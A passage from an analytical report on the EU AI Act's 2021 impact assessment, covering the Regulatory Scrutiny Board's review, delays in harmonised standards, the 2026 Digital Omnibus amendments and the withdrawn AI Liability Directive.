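The judgment on cost is no firmer. The Commission could not estimate the cost of option 2, which would depend on laws that nobody had written. It still called the option cost-effective because it assumed that significant costs would arise only where the benefits justified them, an assumption that would make any future law cost-effective.

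Some of the contractors' findings support a sectoral approach. Renda and colleagues concluded that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and specific use. They also found that no country had yet attempted a comprehensive horizontal law on AI, so the Commission had no working example of the model it preferred. In the United States, they found, draft guidance left AI regulation to individual agencies.

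### How risk-based is the preferred option?

Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, supports risk-based regulation but argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the AI Act are not risk-based. In his view, a risk-based regulator would weigh the harms of a use against its benefits, rely on evidence of how often harm occurs, and adjust the duties to the risk. The Act instead sorts systems into a few categories fixed in advance.

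The impact assessment supports some of this criticism. The European Commission wrote that risks "in reality are not binary" but run continuously from zero to extremely high. Option 3 nevertheless has a single threshold. A system just above it must meet all five requirements, while a system just below it has at most a transparency duty. The Commission meant the codes of conduct in option 3+ to reduce this gap, but companies can ignore them. However, companies need a clear threshold to plan around, and legal certainty was one of the four objectives.

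The threshold also affects what national governments may do. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft covered all AI systems but placed duties on only a few. They warned that the Act could block national rules on AI systems it barely regulates, because an EU law that fully harmonises a field stops member states from adding their own rules.

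The Commission wrote that AI outside the high-risk category "would be shielded from potentially diverging national regulations", and listed this as an advantage for the single market. Elsewhere it made the different claim that member states would choose not to regulate low-risk AI, because they had agreed on the high-risk list and could ask for additions. If the law blocks national rules, a government that finds a new harm has to persuade the rest of the EU before it can act. The Commission counted the benefit of blocking national rules under the single market, but did not count the possible loss of protection under safety and rights.

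### Were the standards ready in time?

The European Commission forecast that harmonised standards would be ready in three to four years, which meant by spring 2025 at the latest. It did not formally request them until May 2023. It set a deadline of April 2025 and later moved it to August 2026.

In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure that lets them publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it gets a positive result in its public enquiry. They can leave the comments for the next version. The quality management standard went through this enquiry stage. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became a harmonised standard under the AI Act on 14 October 2026, five and a half years after the impact assessment.

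The delay undermines the cost estimates as well as the timetable. The Commission had expected standards to spare small companies the work of developing their own methods. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Union acknowledged that delays to standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Option 2 would not necessarily have done better, since sectoral laws would also have needed technical standards for AI.

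The Commission first proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year, according to the law firm Cooley's overview, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

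The postponement also lets more systems escape the rules for longer. If the vendor sells the first copy of its CV-screening tool to a private employer before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design.

### Does one law fit regulated products?

The second assumption was that the horizontal requirements would fit into existing product checks and "complement and not overlap" with revised safety laws. Machinery became a test case in 2026, when the European Union took AI in machinery out of most of the Act and called the result a "sectoral approach". *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from KAN, a German occupational safety and standards body, reports that the change was introduced at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

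The European Union gave more limited relief to other products that stay under the full Act, such as toys and lifts. The Commission can limit the AI Act's duties where a product law has matching duties that protect people equally well or better, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It must also ask the standards bodies for standards that let a manufacturer comply with both laws.

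Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the Act demands too much of high-risk AI, and the EU has only gained time. This is largely right for hiring tools and most other listed uses, because their requirements have hardly changed in substance.

The change for machinery is real, but it differs greatly from option 2 as the Commission defined it in 2021. Machinery law will incorporate the Act's main AI requirements, and manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act until machinery law has its own AI standards. The result is a sectoral law built on shared requirements, the combination that the Commission left out of its comparison.

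## What did the Regulatory Scrutiny Board change?

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft of the impact assessment in December 2020. Commission staff then added much of the detail about the five options, including the table of rejected sub-options. The Board did not ask them to change their preferred option.

### The Board's powers

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board judges the quality of the Commission's evidence and analysis. Its members include Commission officials and people recruited from outside. According to its *Annual Report 2020*, the Board reviews the draft of every impact assessment and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations or a negative one. After a negative opinion, the department in charge must revise and resubmit the draft. The department normally needs a positive opinion before it can start the interservice consultation, in which other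 Commission departments comment on the planned law.

The Board can delay a proposal but cannot veto it. Under the 2020 rules, the vice-president for relations with the other EU institutions could still let a proposal continue after a second negative opinion, and the commissioners then decided whether to adopt it. If they did, they had to explain why they were going ahead without adequate evidence.

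The Regulatory Scrutiny Board often rejected impact assessments on first review. In 2020 it reviewed 41 and gave 19 of them (46%) a negative first opinion, up from 28% in 2018. It thought many drafts were weak because a new Commission had set itself ambitious deadlines. The AI draft also received a negative first opinion, but the resubmitted version received a positive opinion without reservations in 2021. Of the 15 rejected drafts that departments resubmitted during 2020, only two did as well.

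### From rejection to approval

The review took about four months:

- **18 November 2020:** the Commission's digital department submitted its first draft.
- **16 December 2020:** the Board discussed the draft at a meeting. It issued a negative opinion two days later.
- **23 February 2021:** the department submitted a revised draft. (The Commission's own account gives 22 February.)
- **22 March 2021:** this is the date on the published document with both opinions. The Board had approved the second draft by written procedure, without a meeting.
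- **21 April 2021:** the Commission proposed the AI Act and published the impact assessment.

In its first opinion, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) named three main shortcomings. Staff had not made clear how the AI law would interact with other planned laws, especially new liability rules on who must compensate victims of harm. They had described the options mainly by legal form, with too little about their content, and had not presented a complete set or explained why they discarded some. They also had not shown how large the fixed costs of regulated AI would be, or whether those costs could keep small companies out of the market.

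Impact assessments often presented weak policy options that year. In its annual report, the Board complained that some departments compared a directive with a regulation without saying what either would contain. Others left out important choices because they were waiting for political guidance, although an impact assessment is supposed to inform those choices.

The Board also wanted "a firm justification" for the four prohibited practices, and reasons for the high-risk list and its obligations. It asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly changing. It also asked staff to consider alternatives on each of these points, since policymakers would have to choose between them.

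### What the Commission says it changed

Commission staff answered the Board's comments one by one in an annex to the published report. The main changes they listed were these:

| What the Board wanted | What staff said they had done |
|---|---|
| A clear division of work between the AI law, liability rules and product safety laws | Rewrote the introduction and the chapter on the preferred option; listed the product laws affected |
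| Options with real content, including discarded ones | Described each option in detail; added tables of the options and of rejected sub-options |
| Reasons for the prohibitions | Linked the bans to the problems; considered wider bans |
| A basis for the high-risk list | Set out criteria and applied them to each listed use in a new annex |
| Clearer fixed costs | Separated one-off from running costs; added comparisons with other rules |
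| Lessons from the United States, China and South Korea | Added an annex on developments outside the EU |
| Better use of the consultation | Added breakdowns of opinion by type of respondent |
| A definition of success | Described how providers would report incidents and authorities would investigate them; added indicators |

This is the Commission's account of its own work, and without the first draft, outsiders cannot tell how much of the text is new. However, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's second opinion confirmed "substantial changes and significant improvements", particularly in the content of the options and the interaction with other initiatives.

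The published report probably retains a trace of an earlier draft. Its table of contents describes option 3+ as a law with "co-regulation through codes of conduct". Co-regulation usually means that public authorities help make or enforce the rules, but in the chapter the European Commission neither approves nor enforces the codes. Commission staff seem to have weakened the codes at some point. According to the annex, they reworked option 3+, but the Board did not ask for weaker codes in its opinions, so the change may have had a cause other than the Board's review.

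### How well did staff answer?

Staff's response to the Board on the policy options was useful but incomplete. They wrote that they had discarded no main option from the outset, but they added the choices they had rejected within each option. Readers can now see, for example, why staff decided against letting providers classify their own systems. But the published report still has no version of the sectoral approach with shared requirements, and the Board accepted the revised options without asking for one.

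Staff replied that a method based on the severity and likelihood of harm was appropriate for identifying high risks in complex, changing systems. This partly restates the problem, because if a system is unpredictable, an assessor will find the likelihood of harm the hardest part to estimate.

Staff compared the compliance cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system with the cost of other EU rules. In one survey, 40% of small and medium-sized companies had spent more than €10,000 on complying with data protection law in its first year. Registering for value added tax in every member state cost €80,000 to €90,000 a year, and an average conformity assessment for machinery cost €275,000. The Commission admitted that the figures were not strictly comparable. The AI costs look modest by comparison, but this does not show whether small companies could afford them. The vendor of the CV-screening tool also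 has to comply with data protection law, so it would have to pay for both.

The Board had asked specifically for the views of small companies. In a box on costs, the Commission reported that at least 14% of small and medium-sized companies and 13% of large ones had mentioned compliance costs in their position papers on the White Paper. Another annex shows that only 21 small and medium-sized companies submitted such papers, so 14% is about three companies. The Commission also reported that more than three quarters of companies had not explicitly mentioned these costs. That is weak evidence that they were unconcerned, particularly since nobody yet knew which systems the law would cover.

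For monitoring, staff defined success as rapid, trust-based adoption of AI with no violations of safety or fundamental rights. The proposed indicators include serious incidents, investment in AI, the share of companies using it, public trust and the number of national laws that would fragment the single market. The Commission planned to publish an evaluation five years after the law became applicable.

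The enforcement indicator is badly chosen. It is the number of AI systems that companies recall or withdraw from the market, and the Commission counted a lower number as a better result, so an authority that inspected nothing could get a perfect score. The indicator would be more useful if the Commission compared it with the number of systems that authorities had inspected.

The annex contains no direct reply to two of the Board's requests. One was to say more about the costs for public authorities, although the published report has a chapter on them. The other was to consider whether the cost of complying with the AI law should affect the balance between that law and liability rules. If prevention is expensive, for instance, it may make sense to rely more on compensation for some kinds of harm.

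### Costs and benefits in the second draft

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's one remaining objection to the second draft was that staff had not clearly justified the cost figures or given their sources, so it was still hard to judge whether fixed costs would shut out small companies and newcomers. The Board told staff to explain their method, to say where and why their figures differed from the supporting study, and to weigh the help for small companies against the costs.

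Staff responded by expanding the annex on methods and acknowledging in a new passage that support measures would not fully offset the costs for small companies. The Commission's annex links that passage to the Board's second opinion, so this is one of the clearest cases of the Board making the published report more candid. But the Commission still concluded that there would be no barrier to market entry.

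The department had to make these changes before the interservice consultation but did not need a third opinion. The Board therefore approved the draft before seeing a full explanation of the cost figures.

The Board attached the draft's tables of costs and benefits to its opinion. The tables give costs in euros per AI system but no figure for any benefit. The Commission listed four benefits: fewer risks to safety and rights, more trust and legal certainty, wider adoption of AI, and more beneficial applications. It called the first and last "not quantifiable". It called the other two "not directly quantifiable", meaning an estimate would need far more data or many assumptions.

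The missing figures meant that nobody could check whether the benefits of option 3+ exceeded its costs, although it is reasonable not to put a monetary value on avoided violations of fundamental rights. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that 74% of the impact assessments it reviewed in 2020 quantified at least some benefits, excluding cases where it thought this disproportionate. In its second opinion on AI, the Board noted the tables and did not object to the gaps.

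A numerical estimate would not necessarily have helped. In the draft impact assessment on AI liability, the Commission estimated that its preferred option would increase the value of the EU's AI market by between €500 million and €1.1 billion. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022) questioned how credible the estimates were, because the underlying study had not modelled the options that staff were comparing.

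The opinions are an imperfect guide to the final text. The tables list 1 to 25 full-time posts needed to supervise the law in each member state and 5 at EU level, but the published report gives 10 at EU level. The Board warns on its opinions that the draft it reviewed may differ from the final version.

### What the Board left alone

The Board did not reject a horizontal law or recommend another option in either opinion. Its job is to test the reasoning and leave the policy to the commissioners. Its approval means that the second draft was good enough to inform a decision, but it is not evidence that option 3+ was the best choice.

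The Board could have asked harder questions without overstepping this role. In its annual report, it described impact assessments whose summary scores did not match the analysis and tended to favour the option the department already wanted. Option 3+ raised the same concern because its higher single-market score depended on codes of conduct that companies might ignore, but the Board did not mention this in either opinion on AI. It also did not ask what evidence supported the assumption that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk, though it may have done so in the technical comments it sent separately to the department.

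### The liability rules that never came

The Board's complaint about liability mattered more than it might have seemed in 2020. The Commission planned three linked initiatives: the AI law, liability rules due between late 2021 and early 2022, and revisions of product safety laws. The AI law was meant to prevent harm, and the liability rules would compensate people when prevention failed. In the chapter staff rewrote after the Board's first opinion, the Commission said that only the two together could fully address the problems, particularly those of legal certainty and the single market. It also expected the threat of damages to give companies another reason to obey the AI law.

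The Regulatory Scrutiny Board received the liability draft in March 2022 and gave it a positive opinion with reservations. The draft had some of the same faults as the first AI draft. The Board found the set of options incomplete and the choice between them poorly substantiated. Two of the options contained the same measures, except that one added a later review, and the Board wanted both to receive the same scores.

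The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Suppose the CV-screening tool rejects an applicant because of biased training data. To win damages, the applicant may have to prove that the vendor was at fault and that this fault led to the rejection, without being able to examine how the tool works. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the vendor to disclose records that the AI Act requires it to keep. If the vendor had broken a relevant duty under the Act, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the rejection.

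In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Another part of the liability plan survived, a 2024 revision of the EU's Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and help people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data. They do not cover discrimination as such, so the rejected applicant has to rely on national law and existing EU rules against discrimination.

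By the Commission's own reasoning, the AI Act alone leaves part of the original problem unsolved. The gap is most serious for uses that threaten people's rights, because most providers of such systems check their own compliance and would have had more reason to be careful if victims could sue them easily. The withdrawal does not by itself favour another option, since all five would have lacked the same compensation rules. But the Commission never assessed how well option 3+ would work without the liability rules.

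### Less scrutiny for the 2025 amendments

The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment when it proposed to amend the AI Act in November 2025. According to *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission by Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), the Commission considered the amendments targeted and technical, saw no set of policy options that needed comparing, and relied on the impact assessments of the original laws. It instead set out the reasoning, costs and benefits in a staff working document, where it estimated that the wider package of digital amendments would save at least €5 billion by the end of 2029.

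The Board's mandate covers impact assessments, selected evaluations and fitness checks (joint reviews of several existing laws). The staff document was none of these, so the Board presumably did not review it.

The claim that there were no options to compare is unconvincing. The Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, whereas Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates. These policies have different consequences for companies and for the people the rules protect. Moving machinery to its own sectoral law was also a choice between horizontal and sectoral regulation, which staff had examined in 2021.

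Lack of time may have been a better reason for not doing a full assessment. The first impact assessment took nine months from the inception notice to publication, and in November 2025 the high-risk rules were less than nine months from taking effect. A full assessment could easily have come too late for a postponement. Time pressure would justify a quick decision on the dates, but it is a weaker excuse for permanent changes to the law.

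The Commission has also begun a broader fitness check of how the EU's digital laws work together. Renda and colleagues suggest that it could examine effects on innovation more formally than the amendments did. A fitness check falls within the Board's mandate, unlike the 2025 staff document.
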